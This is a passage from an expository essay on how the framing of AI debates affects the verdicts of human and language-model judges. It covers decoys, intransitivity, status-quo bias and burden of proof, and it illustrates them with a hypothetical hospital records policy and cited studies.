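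Separate scoring has a different weakness, which is that it often produces ties. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gave five AI judges 403 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer made appropriate use of what a chatbot knew about its user. Judges that compared the answers picked the right one 89.0% of the time. Judges that scored them separately, from 1 to 5, gave the right answer a higher mark in 63.0% of pairs, the same mark in 35.9% and a lower mark in about 1%. In a debate on values, frequent ties would leave many verdicts to the designer's tie-breaking rule.

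Some of those ties may reflect real indecision, which a format that requires a winner hides. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which values they put first. Such answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the total, depending on the model.

### Numbers alone and numbers together

The evidence closest to Hsee's work on amounts comes from Marks and Vollberg's *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). They asked language models to rate, from −50 to 50, how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. The ratings describe how a model scores amounts and are not evidence that it feels anything. They fitted a curve in which the rating grows in proportion to the amount raised to a power ρ. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating, and if ρ is close to 0, the size of the amount hardly affects the rating.

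Two models did three versions of the task. When each sum appeared in its own prompt, ρ averaged about 0.16 to 0.20. When the models could see their own earlier ratings, it rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. When all the sums appeared in one list, it reached 0.87 to 0.98. The second version resembles the situation of a judge who reads about Policy A on Monday and Policy B on Tuesday.

To see what such curves could do at the hospital, suppose that they also applied to early diagnoses:

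- scored alone, with ρ = 0.2: B's rating is 1.5^0.2 ≈ 1.08 times A's
- scored together, with ρ = 0.95: B's rating is 1.5^0.95 ≈ 1.47 times A's

B has 50% more diagnoses in both cases, but the judge would register an advantage of 8% in one and 47% in the other. It is not known whether models respond to numbers of cancer diagnoses as they do to sums of money. The ratings also did not reliably predict the models' choices between gambles better than the sums of money did, so a change in ratings might not change a verdict.

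No known experiment compares joint with separate evaluation in a debate about values. An experimenter could run one using the procedures that Arnesen and colleagues devised, presenting the same two speeches, one for A and one for B, as ensembled consultancy and as double consultancy, then counting the verdicts for each policy. Until someone does this, the claim that debate favours countable strengths rests on evidence from shoppers, AI graders and models that rate small sums of money.

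### Which two options meet

The designer of a two-sided debate has to choose the two sides. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, took 307 moral dilemmas with two options each and added two more options to each dilemma. One was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in a person the original options ignored. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time. A debate between the original two options would often have left out the answer that most people preferred.

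Fifteen language models given the same choices picked an added option 41% of the time when a person had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. People picked the human-written and GPT-5-written additions at nearly the same rate. The two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap in the models' choices.

A third option can also change the result without winning. A decoy is worse than one of its two rivals in every respect but not worse than the other in every respect, so nobody has a good reason to choose it. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard test, introduced by Huber and colleagues in 1982, in which one group chooses between two products and another group chooses among the same two products and a decoy. *Maximin Safety* (2015) recounts an example in which 36% of people chose a Cross pen over $6. When the experimenters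 added an inferior pen, 46% chose the Cross pen.

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) gives a formal account in which the decoy works by changing how the other options rank. A simplified version fits the hospital. Suppose a judge counts how many rivals each policy beats on consent and on diagnoses, and gives consent a weight of 0.45 and diagnoses a weight of 0.55. With two policies, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.55, so B wins. Now add Policy D, which asks for permission on a form that many patients can't follow and finds 150 cancers. It is worse than A on both counts but better than B on consent:

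- A = 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.45
- B = 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.10

A now wins, although nothing about A or B has changed and the judge's weights are the same.

The decoy doesn't need its own advocate. According to *Maximin Safety*, the effect can occur even when the decoy is only a recent memory. In a two-sided debate, A's advocate could therefore describe Policy D as a scheme that another hospital tried, and hope that A looks better beside it.

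Decoys don't always work. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) found no decoy effect in an experiment with lotteries, perhaps because people found it hard to see that one lottery was worse than another. AI systems may also respond differently. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested a commercial model that sorts texts into categories, such as types of request from bank customers. When they added a category similar to the leading wrong answer, it took support from that answer and raised the odds on the right one by about 10%. This suggests that a near-copy of Policy B could hurt B by splitting its support, although it was not a strict test of a decoy, because the added category resembled the wrong answer without being inferior to it. Scoring each category with its own yes-or-no question removed the influence of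 the other categories, but the model then picked the right one 8.7 percentage points less often.

Tripathi and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when AI judges ranked three answers. Replacing the third answer reversed the judges' ranking of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on where the third answer appeared.

### A cycle among three policies

With more than two options, a designer might hold a series of debates in which each winner faces the next option. This works if the judge's verdicts are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Verdicts may not be transitive if they depend on how each option looks next to the other one in the debate.

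A third policy for the hospital, Policy C, uses patients' records unless they object and leads to 250 cancer diagnoses. Suppose the judge cares most about consent, but ignores small differences in it and decides those cases by the number of diagnoses.

- **A against C.** Asking first and allowing objections seem close enough, so the judge looks at the diagnoses. C wins, 250 to 200.
- **C against B.** Allowing objections and not asking also seem fairly close. B wins, 300 to 250.
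- **A against B.** The gap between asking and not asking is too large to ignore. A wins on consent.

So C beats A, B beats C and A beats B. Each verdict has a sensible reason behind it, and together they form a circle. If the winner of the first debate meets the remaining policy, the schedule decides everything:

| First debate | Winner | Second debate | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
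| C against B | B | B against A | A |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The policy that is not in the first debate wins. Changing which policies debate first can therefore change the probability that A wins from 0 to 1, the largest effect a format can have.

AI judges do produce cycles, though usually less neatly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models judge answers from three chatbots at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts broke transitivity for 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so for 21% to 23%. Bias towards an answer's position on the page caused only part of the problem. Averaged over all the instructions, the verdicts showed no full cycles among the chatbots, but the ranking still changed with the common opponent, the chatbot that all the others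 were compared with. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of common opponent often mattered at least as much as the choice of judge.

The inconsistency seems greater on moral questions. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as a breach of loyalty or a breach of fairness. Each model answered 12 sets of these questions. Only 36 of the 60 sets of answers fitted a single ranking of the values, even though a model had to follow that ranking only half the time on each pair. When the requirement was 90%, only 8 sets fitted. Averaging each model's answers made four of the five models appear to have a clear moral ranking, but the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets.

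*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports a milder case. Several models preferred tradition to conformity 70% of the time and conformity to stimulation 80% of the time, but split evenly between tradition and stimulation. A fixed ranking of the three values would put tradition well ahead of stimulation.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports the more favourable finding that, as language models grow larger, a single scale of value predicts their choices between states of the world more accurately. Wasson and colleagues' results don't rule that out, because GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five models they tested and its choices fitted a ranking in 10 of 12 sets. The models in that study also answered without reasoning first, so a judge that has read a debate and thought about it might be more consistent. The advocates might instead push it towards a different attribute in each contest,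 as in the hospital cycle.

### Which mode deserves more trust

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable in general and that the right one depends on the goal, which might be to make consumers better off, prevent discrimination or deter wrongdoing. He calls it "far too simple" to conclude that joint evaluation is obviously better because it gives the judge more information. He agrees that people who see one option alone may ignore something important because they can't assess it. But people who see two may give too much weight to a feature that hardly affects anyone's experience, or let the particular contrast distort their judgment. Manipulators can exploit either mode.

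In their work on distinction bias, Hsee and Zhang argue that people compare options when they choose but afterwards live with only one. Someone who hears two loudspeakers in a shop may pay a great deal for a difference she would never notice at home. On this view, evaluating each option separately is closer to how she will experience the one she chooses, so it may predict her satisfaction better.

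The argument is weaker for the hospital. If 300 patients are diagnosed early instead of 200, each of the extra 100 experiences the full benefit of an early diagnosis, even though no patient experiences the difference between the totals. If a judge misses this when reading about one policy alone, a comparison corrects the oversight. Experience is also a poor measure of what is wrong with Policy B. A patient who never learns that the hospital used her records may feel nothing, yet many people would say that the hospital wronged her.

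Sunstein's worry that a verdict can depend on the particular contrast still applies. Policy B's 300 diagnoses look impressive next to 200 but would look poor next to 400, and the judge doesn't choose which figure appears. Sunstein thinks that a global evaluation, which considers the whole range of relevant options, would be much better in the right circumstances but is often not feasible. Even if the judge in the hospital cycle saw A, B and C together, she would find that no ranking fits all three of her verdicts, and she would still have to decide which one to give up.

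## Does calling one option the baseline give it a head start?

The judge in the hospital cycle compared policies that did not yet exist, so she could choose any of them without overturning anything. Real hospitals usually have a policy already. Once a debate names one option as the baseline, the judge has to decide whether to keep it or replace it. People often choose differently when the question is framed this way, because they tend to favour an option that is described as the present state or the default. Psychologists call this status-quo bias.

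### A safety budget and two colleges

Samuelson and Zeckhauser named the bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In one of their problems, which Horton, Filippas and Manning recount in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2026), a national commission divides a safety budget between car research and road research. Respondents choose whether car research gets 70%, 60%, 50% or 30% of the budget, and road research gets the rest. Samuelson and Zeckhauser varied the commission's current split, and people were more likely to choose a split when it was the current one.

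Labelling one option as the current split also changed how the options were worded. When 60/40 was the current split, it was described as maintaining the present amounts, while 70/30 was described as cutting the road programme by 10% of the budget and raising the car programme by the same amount. Readers of that version therefore saw what each change would take away.

In *Revisiting Status Quo Bias* (2021), Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the original problems with just over 600 Americans. They found strong support for the bias in the budget problem, in a choice of investments and in a choice between two college jobs, but not in a choice of car colour.

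Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, moved the three successful problems into a conversation with a chatbot and tested 1,100 people. In the college problem, College A has great prestige and offers a fair chance of a permanent post, while College B has little prestige but offers a good chance. One group chose as new graduates with offers from both colleges. A second group chose as people who already worked at A and could stay or move to B, and a third as people who worked at B and could stay or move to A. Pilli and Nallur again found a robust bias.

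A lecturer who already works at College A may have a house and friends nearby, while a new graduate would not, so part of that difference could be sensible. The budget problem is better evidence about the hospital case, because it asks about public policy and the people answering it don't have to give anything up.

A second study suggests that a tiring conversation can strengthen such biases. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, gave 1,648 people six problems, three about the status quo and three about framing, where the same facts appear in different words. Before each decision, a chatbot either asked easy yes-or-no questions or described a chain of items in terms of one another, and people had to remember the last item. For example, one musician performed twice as many shows as the first, the next earned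 half the first one's pay, and so on. People who had the harder conversation reported more mental effort, and some of the biases grew significantly stronger. A judge in a long debate also has to keep track of many claims at once, although those claims at least concern the decision she has to make.

### Doing nothing

In most of these problems, keeping the present state also means doing nothing. Ritov and Baron separated the two in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases* (1992) by describing situations that would change unless someone acted. People preferred inaction even when it brought change, and they reacted more strongly to bad outcomes caused by action. Much of what looks like attachment to the present state could therefore be omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, credit later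 work by Schweitzer with clarifying that the two biases have distinct mechanisms.

The hospital's rules could also separate status-quo bias from omission bias. Suppose the hospital now asks for permission under Policy A, but A expires in December and Policy B replaces it unless the board votes to renew A. Status-quo bias would favour A as the present policy, while omission bias would favour B because it takes effect without a vote. In the more usual case, where A continues until the board replaces it, both biases favour A, so an experimenter who just calls A the baseline can't tell which of them influenced the judge.

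### How large are default effects?

A default takes effect if a person makes no choice. Researchers have studied defaults in decisions such as pension saving and organ donation, and they disagree about how much difference a default usually makes.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) covered choice architecture more widely, combining more than 450 results from over 200 studies, and found an average effect of 0.43. Changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults, had larger effects than changes to the information provided.

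Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, so an average of published studies can be too high. In their reply to Mertens and colleagues, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found a corrected average effect of 0.04. But effects varied a great deal, so some interventions may work well even if the average one does not. The evidence on structural changes was inconclusive.

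Standard deviations are hard to picture when there are only two options. A common conversion multiplies the effect by about 1.81 to give a change in the logarithm of the odds. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, making one of them the default would then raise its share from 50% to:

- 77%, with an effect of 0.68
- 69%, with an effect of 0.43
- 52%, with an effect of 0.04

The corrected figure combines defaults with reminders, labels and much else, so it does not estimate the effect of defaults alone. None of these figures transfers directly to a debate either, because many people end up with a default by never returning the form, whereas a debate judge has to give a verdict. The budget problem, in which everyone had to choose, is therefore a closer model than a pension scheme.

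### Causes that could reach a judge

Some explanations of status-quo bias only work if the person choosing has something at stake. A debate judge usually has nothing at stake, so those explanations may not apply to her.

The effort of switching is one of these. A worker who wants a different pension fund has to read documents and fill in a form, but a judge writes one letter whichever policy she prefers. She still has to think, though, and she can avoid some of that effort by choosing to leave the hospital as it is. This would matter most in close debates. A formal burden of proof on the side proposing change would make it a rule, because that side would lose if the judge remained undecided.

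Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The judge won't lose any privacy herself, but she can count the patients' losses. It's uncertain whether she would weigh them as heavily as her own, but the respondents who divided the safety budget were also choosing mainly for other people, and they still showed the bias.

A judge may also read the baseline as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults worked better when people took them as the designer's recommendation or as a reflection of the status quo. If a hospital has followed Policy A for ten years, somebody presumably had reasons for adopting it, and the judge has some evidence that it works tolerably well, so it is reasonable to give A a little credit. That credit is a mistake if the debate's designer picked the baseline by tossing a coin. One way to separate this effect from loss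 aversion is to pick the baseline by coin toss and tell only half the judges. Among those judges, any advantage from reading the baseline as advice should disappear, while any advantage from loss aversion should remain.

Pilli and Nallur also mention regret. A judge may expect to regret a bad outcome more if she voted for change than if she voted to leave things alone. This applies more to a hospital board member, whose verdict has consequences, than to a volunteer in an experiment. An AI model has no forms to fill in or job to lose, but it may still favour the baseline because its training text comes from people who favour baselines.

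### When losses count double

Suppose a judge scores both policies for privacy and health. Policy A gets 6 for privacy and 4 for health, and Policy B gets 4 and 7. If the question sets no baseline and the judge adds up the scores, B wins 11 to 10.

Now suppose she starts from the baseline and counts every loss double. If A is the baseline, switching to B loses 2 points of privacy and gains 3 of health. If B is the baseline, switching to A gains 2 points of privacy and loses 3 of health.

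| Baseline | Value of switching | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | (no switch to value; totals are A 10, B 11) | B |
| Policy A | 3 − (2 × 2) = −1 | A |
| Policy B | 2 − (2 × 3) = −4 | B |

The scores are the same in every row. B wins without a baseline, but it can't win once A is called the baseline, because its extra 3 points for health don't make up for a privacy loss that now counts as 4 points.

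The result depends on how much extra weight losses receive. Call that weight λ, so that λ = 2 means that losses count double. Let g be what B gains over A in health, and l what it gives up in privacy. With A as the baseline, A survives if λ × l is greater than g. With B as the baseline, B survives if λ × g is greater than l. The baseline therefore wins from either starting point when

1/λ < g/l < λ

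In the example, g/l is 3/2, or 1.5, which lies between 0.5 and 2. B would win from either starting point if losses counted only 1.4 times as much as gains, or if B found enough cancers to score 9 for health, which would raise g/l to 2.5. So the head start decides the verdict only in debates that would have been fairly close.

Judges will differ in how heavily they weigh losses. Suppose 100 judges all accept the scores above, but 60 count losses double while 40 treat losses and gains alike. All 100 choose B when B is the baseline, but 60 choose A when A is the baseline. The format effect is then 60 percentage points, even though no judge has changed her scores.

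Advocates can also argue about the starting point. If the question sets no baseline, A's advocate might say that patients would lose the right to decide who reads their records. B's advocate might answer that 100 patients lose an early diagnosis every year the hospital keeps asking permission. Each describes the rival policy as a loss. If the question names A as the baseline, the first description sounds natural and the second sounds strained, because the hospital has never had the extra diagnoses to lose.

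### Language models that stay and language models that switch

Horton and colleagues first used language models as simulated people in a 2023 draft, with now-obsolete versions of GPT-3. In their 2026 revision, they gave the safety-budget problem to five later models. Each model played 24 characters, a car owner and a non-owner for each of twelve views about the importance of car and road safety. Every character faced all four versions of the problem, each with a different split as the current one. A person would soon notice that only the current split had changed, but the models kept no memory of their earlier answers.

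All five models favoured whichever split was labelled as current. Horton and colleagues measured this by fitting a statistical model to the roughly 7,000 choices, where the coefficient β is how much the label adds to an option's appeal. The label multiplies the odds of choosing an option by e^β. If two options are otherwise equally attractive, the probability of choosing the labelled one is e^β / (e^β + 1), shown in the last column.

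| Model | β | Implied share for the baseline, two equal options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.931 | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.911 | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0.762 | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.703 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 0.316 | 58% |

If a debate between Policies A and B were evenly balanced and the judge behaved like GPT-4 in this experiment, moving the label from B to A would raise A's chance of winning from 28% to 72%. With GPT-4o, it would rise from 42% to 58%. These are extrapolations from a problem with four options and no debate.

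The models were also less likely to choose a split the further it was from the current one. A baseline might therefore help the options closest to it. Policy C, which uses records unless patients object, is closer to A than Policy B is, so it could do better against B in a debate where A is the baseline.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, found the opposite. On average, the 20 models they tested strongly preferred whichever option was not labelled the status quo. They used 200 invented management decisions, with five versions of each. Every test offered two options and called one of them the status quo, then swapped the label. The models could reason about the options before answering on a seven-point scale. Of the 30 biases in the study, only this one and the disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have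 risen and keep those that have fallen, were strongly reversed.

The same models did show loss aversion in a separate test, with an average score of 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. Loss aversion in one task evidently doesn't guarantee a preference for the baseline in another, so the previous section's arithmetic may describe some human judges but not an AI judge.

Neither team explains the disagreement, but there are several possible reasons. The safety-budget problem is famous, and Horton and colleagues warn that a model can repeat a published result it has memorised. The management decisions were new, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for those answers. Business writing also tends to praise change, so a model playing a manager with a decision to make may infer that it is expected to act. The difference may also come from the characters, since Horton and colleagues gave theirs opinions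 about road safety. A hospital debate resembles both studies, because it concerns public policy but a manager might well make the decision. We can't predict even the direction of the effect for an AI judge from this evidence.

Huang and colleagues reused the management tests in 2026 with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. They report status-quo bias only as part of a family of judgment biases that also includes anchoring and sunk costs, so their results don't settle its direction either. They also tried an obvious remedy, telling the models to think carefully, rely on objective facts and evaluate all options fairly. This lowered accuracy on the judgment biases slightly, by 4.4 percentage points on their measure. The same kind of instruction worked well against the tendency to pick the first answer on a list.

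Pilli and Nallur instead used language models to predict what the people in their experiments would choose. In both studies, GPT models reproduced the human preference for the status quo, and in the larger one the GPT-4 family matched people better than GPT-5 did. A designer could use such a model to guess how a baseline will affect human judges before recruiting any. But a model that predicts a person's bias may not show the same bias when it gives its own verdict.

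### The pull of "no"

The studies so far asked for a choice between options. A question such as "Should the hospital replace Policy A with Policy B?" calls for a yes or no, and language models may be biased toward one of those words.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested this in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025). They first compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When the benefits of an action conflicted with a moral rule, they showed a stronger omission bias, usually endorsing inaction. A second study, with 474 people, reversed the wording of the questions so that "no" sometimes meant acting. Unlike the people, most of the models leaned towards "no", so they could give opposite advice about the same dilemma when the wording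 changed. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

Cheung and colleagues then compared models before and after the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases. If so, training on human text is not enough to explain the biases, and a model's developer could in principle change them.

Of the model studies, this one is the most relevant to value questions, because its dilemmas have no agreed answer. It also shows why an experimenter needs more than two versions of the hospital question, since the baseline and the meaning of "no" can vary separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI judge would choose A half the time under neutral wording, the baseline label adds 10 percentage points to a policy's chances, and being the "no" answer adds 15.

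| Question | Baseline | "No" favours | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the hospital replace A with B? | A | A | 75% |
| Should the hospital keep A instead of adopting B? | A | B | 45% |
| Should the hospital replace B with A? | B | B | 25% |
| Should the hospital keep B instead of adopting A? | B | A | 55% |

A's chances fall from 75% to 25% between the two "replace" questions, and the baseline accounts for 20 of those 50 points, which is the difference between the average of the first two rows and the average of the last two. The other 30 come from the word "no". In the second row, A loses more often than not even though it is the baseline. An experimenter who used only the two "replace" questions might attribute all 50 points to the baseline.

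The same preference could affect debates about a single proposal, like those in the DeepMind experiment. If only Policy B were up for criticism, a judge that leaned towards "no" would favour whatever the hospital was already doing.

### What happens when the options have advocates

In their debate experiments, Arnesen, Carro, Elasky, Kenton and their colleagues did not label one answer as the current state and then move the label to the other, so the results can't show whether a baseline changes the verdict in an AI debate. The claim that it does is inferred from how people and models answered short written problems, and the direction of the effect differed between models.

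Debate could weaken the effect. B's advocate can point out that the hospital adopted Policy A before anyone knew how many cancers it would miss, which removes the reason for treating the baseline as advice. The advocate can also restate the missed diagnoses as losses. But if the judge is inclined to leave things alone, A's advocate has the easier task, because raising doubts about B may be enough. The research on conversations also gives a reason to expect the effect to be stronger in a long debate than in a short one, at least with human judges.

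A small experiment could measure this. It would run the debate with A as the baseline, with B as the baseline and with no baseline, and the judge would choose between the two policies instead of answering "yes" or "no". If the judge responded as strongly as GPT-4o did to the safety budget, the share of verdicts for A would differ by about 16 percentage points between the two labelled versions. With 200 debates in each version, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points, small enough to detect such an effect. Adding the label to finished transcripts from the version with no baseline would then isolate its influence on the judge.

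## When is it reasonable to make one side carry the burden of proof?

If that experiment found that judges favour whichever policy is labelled the baseline, the judges would not necessarily be making a mistake. The burden of proof determines which side loses if neither persuades the judge, and a designer may have good reasons to place it on one side. A criminal court deliberately favours the accused, and a hospital that changed its rules whenever an argument narrowly favoured a change would waste a lot of its staff's time.

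The wording of a debate can put the burden of proof on one side. Under a motion such as "This hospital should adopt Policy B", one advocate has to prove the claim, and the other can win by finding fault with the proof. A yes-or-no question about replacing the present policy usually has the same effect. A designer can also ask a neutral question and add a rule that ties go to Policy A. With that rule, an undecided judge at least knows how to decide. With only a motion, judges have to guess how much proof is required, and they may guess differently.

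### Presumption

*A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) begins its survey of presumption with Richard Whately, who wrote *Elements of Rhetoric* (1846). Whately described a presumption in favour of a position as "such a pre-occupation of the ground, as implies that it must stand good" until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. He did not mean that the position was probably correct. His examples include presumptions in favour of an accused person's innocence, a person's right to property they already hold, and every existing institution.

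Whately also thought that one presumption could cancel another. He argued that every restriction is an evil in itself, so anyone who defends one must show that it is necessary. Both presumptions apply to the hospital. Policy A is an existing practice, which puts the burden on B's advocate. But A also restricts what doctors may do with records they already hold, which puts the burden on A's advocate. Whately left such conflicts to common sense, which doesn't help a judge when both advocates claim the presumption.

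Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that a court has the authority to set presumptions, but nobody has that authority in everyday arguments. Outside an institution, he thought, a presumption in favour of existing policies might be only an appeal to popular opinion. In an AI debate, the designer has the authority to impose a burden of proof that the debaters must accept, but still needs a reason for placing it on one side.

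Cronkhite argued in 1966 that in formal debate the burden of proof falls on whoever starts the dispute, and the position under attack gets the presumption whether or not it is the status quo. If a hospital is choosing between options A and B, a motion to adopt B gives the presumption to A, while a motion to reject B gives it to B, even if the hospital has never used B. Godden and Walton object that this makes presumption a mere counterpart of the burden of proof, with no separate function.

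Walton's own account concerns single claims within an argument. A speaker who asserts something must normally be ready to support it, but one who presumes something asks the other side to accept it without proof so that the discussion can move on. If the other side lets it pass, both are committed to it, and anyone who later wants to reject it must give a good reason. Suppose A's advocate says, "Let's take it that patients who never return the form would have refused." If B's advocate doesn't object at once, they will need evidence to reopen the point. This shifts the burden of proof on that claim, but not in the debate as a whole.

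Godden and Walton point out that a presumption takes a speaker as little work as an assumption but supports an argument as much as an assertion. A speaker therefore does best to presume as many premises as possible, and an alert opponent does best to refuse them all. An AI debater that has learned to win might discover both tactics. Godden and Walton also hold that rebutting a presumption should normally require less than proving its opposite. B's advocate would need to show only that some of the silent patients may have lost the form. The claim would then be open again, and both sides could argue about it on the evidence.

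### Win rates in competitive debating

The results of judged student debates might show how much the burden of proof matters. Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, assembled a large dataset of rounds in National Forensics Association Lincoln-Douglas debate, an American college format, to test whether the format had favoured one side over the past twelve years, either overall or on particular topics. Monash Debaters' *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges* compares the two groups' decisions and checks for bias towards particular positions in the debate.

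Such tests need about 1,100 debates to put a true win rate of 53% two standard errors away from 50%.

Even a precise win rate would be hard to interpret. One side may win more often because it has the presumption, speaks last or has the easier side of the motion. An even split wouldn't show that the presumption has no effect, since organisers try to choose motions that both sides can win and may have unknowingly offset it. Judges in these competitions also usually reward the better debating, so a student can win with the worse policy. Tournament records can show that a format is lopsided, but they can't supply a figure for the hospital.

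### What the stakes justify

A simple model shows how heavy a burden should be. Let p be the judge's probability that Policy B is better than Policy A, all things considered. Switching from A to B gains G if B is better and loses L if it is worse. It also costs c either way, for new forms, retraining and so on. The expected value of switching is

pG − (1 − p)L − c

which is positive when

p > (L + c) / (G + L)

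With G and L both equal to 10 and c equal to 4, the threshold is 14/20, or 0.7. A judge who is 65% confident that B is better should then keep A, and there is nothing biased about doing so. Other stakes give other thresholds:

| Situation | G | L | c | B must be better with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes, free switch | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal stakes, costly switch | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.70 |
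| The hospital can undo a mistake after a year | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A mistake would be hard to repair | 10 | 30 | 4 | 0.85 |
| B might be a great improvement | 30 | 10 | 4 | 0.35 |

In the last row, the hospital should switch even if the judge thinks B is probably worse, so the burden lies on A's advocate. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't favour the present policy. Bostrom and Ord (2006) likewise argue in *The Reversal Test* that uncertainty counts against a risky reform only if expected losses are greater than expected gains.

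Now suppose that the hospital already uses B and the question is whether to go back to A. The gain and the loss change places, and the judge should switch to A if p is below (L − c)/(G + L). In the example, that is 6/20, or 0.3. So if p is between 0.3 and 0.7, the hospital should keep whichever policy it has. The width of this range is

2c / (G + L)

which is zero when switching is free. In this model, only the cost of switching can justify a verdict that depends on which policy came first. A large L works differently. If B could do three times as much harm as good and switching cost nothing, B would have to be better with a probability above 0.75, both to replace A and to survive if the hospital already had it. That burden belongs to the dangerous policy, new or old.

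Experience with a policy can justify some confidence in it, but p already includes that evidence. A judge who also raises the threshold because A has worked well for ten years counts the same evidence twice.

Status-quo bias raises the burden of proof further. Suppose a judge counts the possible loss from switching double, as some people did in the last section's example, so that L feels like 20. The stakes alone put her threshold at 0.7, and the bias raises it to 24/30, or 0.8. If she is 75% confident that B is better, she will keep A, even though switching has an expected value of 7.5 − 2.5 − 4 = 1.

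On a value question, though, G and L have no agreed units, so two sensible people could settle on thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 without either being biased. We can't tell whether a judge's threshold is biased just by looking at it, so it would help to have a way to check.

### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test in their work on technologies that might safely raise human intelligence. Many critics thought that raising it would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord suggested asking these critics whether it would be good to lower intelligence. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that people now happen to have the best level of intelligence, or at least a better one than any nearby.

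The reversal test applies to anything that can increase or decrease by degrees. Someone who thinks both an increase and a decrease would be bad should explain why the current level is better than either. Few points on a long scale are better than their neighbours on both sides, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were. If they can't explain it, they have reason to suspect status-quo bias.

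Suppose the hospital deletes patients' scans after ten years. Keeping them for twelve would help doctors find a few more cancers but reduce privacy, and a judge rejects the proposal because privacy matters more. She should then consider eight years. Privacy may well outweigh the extra diagnoses there too, in which case she can consistently favour the shorter period and passes the test. If she rejects eight years as well, she needs a reason why ten is right, beyond the fact that the hospital has always kept scans for that long. For example, the law might require ten years, or most recurrences of a cancer might show up within ten years and very few after that.

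Defenders of the present value can often answer the test well. Bostrom and Ord accept that the United States might be right to keep its customary measurements, even though the metric system is better, because the costs of switching could exceed the benefits. They also see no net benefit in making everyone four inches taller, since clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's present heights. Both answers rely on c in the threshold model. Defenders can also point to risk, if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

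The President's Council on Bioethics nearly applied the reversal test to its own position in 2004. After expressing doubts about much longer human lives, it asked whether people should then want to undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan. It said it would not favour that and denied that the present average was ideal, but left the matter there. Bostrom and Ord complain that the Council should have given an argument.

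People most often answer the reversal test by pointing to transition costs, but judging the size of those costs takes intuition, which the same bias can affect. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a double reversal test. In their story, a chemical in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, which will make everyone more intelligent than before. It would be absurd to poison the water to prevent this. They argue that it would therefore have been good to use the therapy even if nobody had been poisoned, because the outcome is the same.

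A similar case could arise with the hospital's archive. A fault makes the oldest two years of scans unreadable, so the hospital stores twelve years of scans to have ten usable years. An engineer later repairs the fault, making all twelve years readable. If the judge sees no reason to delete the extra two years, she seems to have accepted the policy she rejected before.

Her two answers may still be consistent. The hospital paid for the extra storage while the fault lasted, so a judge who objected only to that expense has no objection left. It is also possible that the bias that first made her reject twelve years now makes her keep the scans, because once the engineer has repaired the fault, twelve years is the status quo and deleting scans is an action. The double test is most convincing when reversing the change would be absurd, as with the water supply. Deleting some old scans is not absurd,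 so the test is less convincing here.

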